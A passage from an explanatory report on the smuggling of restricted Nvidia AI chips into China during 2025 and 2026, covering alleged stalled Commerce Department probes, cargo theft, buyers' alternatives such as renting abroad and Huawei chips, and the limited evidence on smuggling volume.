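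If cautious people leave first, the trade becomes more concentrated. In a hypothetical market, 100 small dealers each move 10 servers a month and two large operators each move 1,000. Frightening away half of the small dealers cuts the monthly total from 3,000 to 2,500, or by 17%, and leaves the large operators with 80% of what remains. Catching one of the two would then remove 40% of the trade, up from 33% before, although the people left would be harder to catch.

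Four people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement arm alleged that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. One source said 50 or 60 cases were cut back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Investigators reportedly began taking leads to the FBI instead. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called any allegation of interference "completely false".

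In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's general counsel wrote to the investigators in August 2025, but the investigators declined to meet him. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that, despite the headline, this doesn't establish that Nvidia got favourable treatment. None of the reporting shows that a smuggler asked for protection. But if investigations of large customers stalled, those customers ran less risk than a small dealer in Los Angeles, and enforcement would have pushed the trade towards them.

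Most of the novices who started brokering B300s in Shenzhen in 2026 worked inside China, where reselling is legal, so they are weak evidence against the idea that risk drives out the inexperienced. They do show that high prices quickly attract new brokers, but there was never a shortage of brokers.

Thieves may also be entering the trade. The value of stolen cargo in California rose by 29% in 2026, from $277 million to $356 million, mostly because of Nvidia hardware, according to 24 Chasa's *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми*, a Bulgarian summary of New York Post reporting. In August a truck posing as a food transporter collected $11.4 million of Nvidia hardware in Oakland and disappeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*. The Post thinks China is the most likely destination for such goods,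 but nobody has traced them there. Theft couldn't replace a large smuggling channel, though. Even if the whole $79 million increase consisted of B300 servers at $550,000 each, it would come to about 144 machines, or a day and a half of smuggling at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025.

### What buyers did instead

Buyers who couldn't get or afford a smuggled Blackwell server in 2026 had several alternatives, most of which didn't require another restricted chip to cross the border.

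| Alternative | New restricted chip smuggled? | Main limit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Renting inside China | No | High rents, little spare capacity |
| Renting abroad | No | Licence rule of November 2026 |
| Older A100 servers | Mostly no | Limited stock, weaker chips |
| Modified gaming cards | Sometimes | Suited mainly to running models |
| Repaired chips | No | Supply of broken boards for parts |
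| Huawei chips | No | Output and software |

Gaming cards became attractive because running a finished model requires less powerful hardware than training one, and the Financial Times found buyers modifying them to run models, according to Tom's Hardware. Gupta and colleagues had already cited reports of Chinese companies using RTX 3090 and 4090 cards for AI in 2023.

GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware-review site, describes independent shops in China that salvage components from dead circuit boards of banned chips and modify them by hand. These shops make Nvidia's refusal to repair smuggled chips less of an obstacle, at least for older and simpler cards, and keep chips smuggled years ago in service, so China's stock of computing power falls more slowly than the flow of new chips.

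Renting chips abroad was probably the largest alternative to smuggling. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres (MeriTalk). A data centre called A201 is due to open in Malaysia in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia servers. The New York Times expected it to supply a Chinese technology giant, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

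The November rule may push some of this business back towards smuggling, because it leaves Chinese companies wanting chips at home and data-centre owners abroad with servers to sell. Stan reports that a vendor called GPU Mart credited the rule with a surge in B300 sales. Nvidia has told its partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, but that doesn't affect servers already there. By early December the rule had been in force for only two weeks, too short a time to tell whether any of those servers had moved.

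Huawei's Ascend 950PR, launched in March 2026, was the main domestic alternative for running models. Large data centres were still testing it in June, output was limited, and Huawei's software was far behind Nvidia's. Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told AFP that training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering, according to HeadTopics. Huawei said in September that its next chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

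Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long warned that American restrictions help rivals such as Huawei, though Nvidia has an interest in making that argument because stricter rules cost it sales. Huawei's faster schedule fits his warning. But Beijing also restricted the H20 and held back the H200 after Washington had allowed them. Looser American rules would not have restored all of Nvidia's lost sales, and the Chinese government seems to want domestic chips whether or not Nvidia's are available.

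### Signs of volume after March 2026

Nobody has published a count of the chips smuggled since the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. Its researchers wrote in April that the disruption of several major operations might reduce smuggling, but that the future was unclear.

The best evidence that smuggling has fallen is still the traders' complaint that investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia had cut off their re-export routes. The traders have stock to sell and may gain from exaggerating the disruption, but their account fits what is known of the large schemes, which depended on a few people whom prosecutors have now charged.

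Most of the evidence that smuggling continued shows only that chips were still on sale. GZERO Media reported that Chinese research institutes and universities were still acquiring restricted chips in November 2026, but those chips could have entered the country long before. Even a B300 server offered in Shenzhen that month could have arrived in late 2025. The 30 servers that Malaysian officers seized in October are better evidence that shipments continued, if they were bound for China.

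C4ADS argues that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume of diverted chips. If it repeated the same search of Chinese purchase records for 2026, a change in the count might still indicate whether diversion was rising or falling. Its published count of purchases ends in January 2026.

Court cases can't yet show whether enforcement reduces smuggling or moves it, because they take time to build. Investigators have to collect bank records, identify the buyer behind the front company and often wait for foreign police. The American charges brought in 2026 concern shipments or orders from 2023 to 2025, although NDTV Profit reports that prosecutors say Lui's alleged conspiracy went on until at least mid-August.

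If the former officials who spoke to CBS News are right, stalled cases lengthened the delay in Washington. They said the Supermicro investigation began at Commerce before the FBI joined. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* found that the department had added nobody to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, since 9 October 2025. Former staff also alleged that directors took no action on suspicious activity officers had found at sites in Southeast Asia. CBS News later gave the gap in listings as 18 months, which doesn't match that date.

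The number of new cases therefore reflects what investigators were able to do more than what smugglers were doing. If shipments from April 2026 take 21 months to lead to charges, about as long as Lui's did, the first charges will come in about January 2028.
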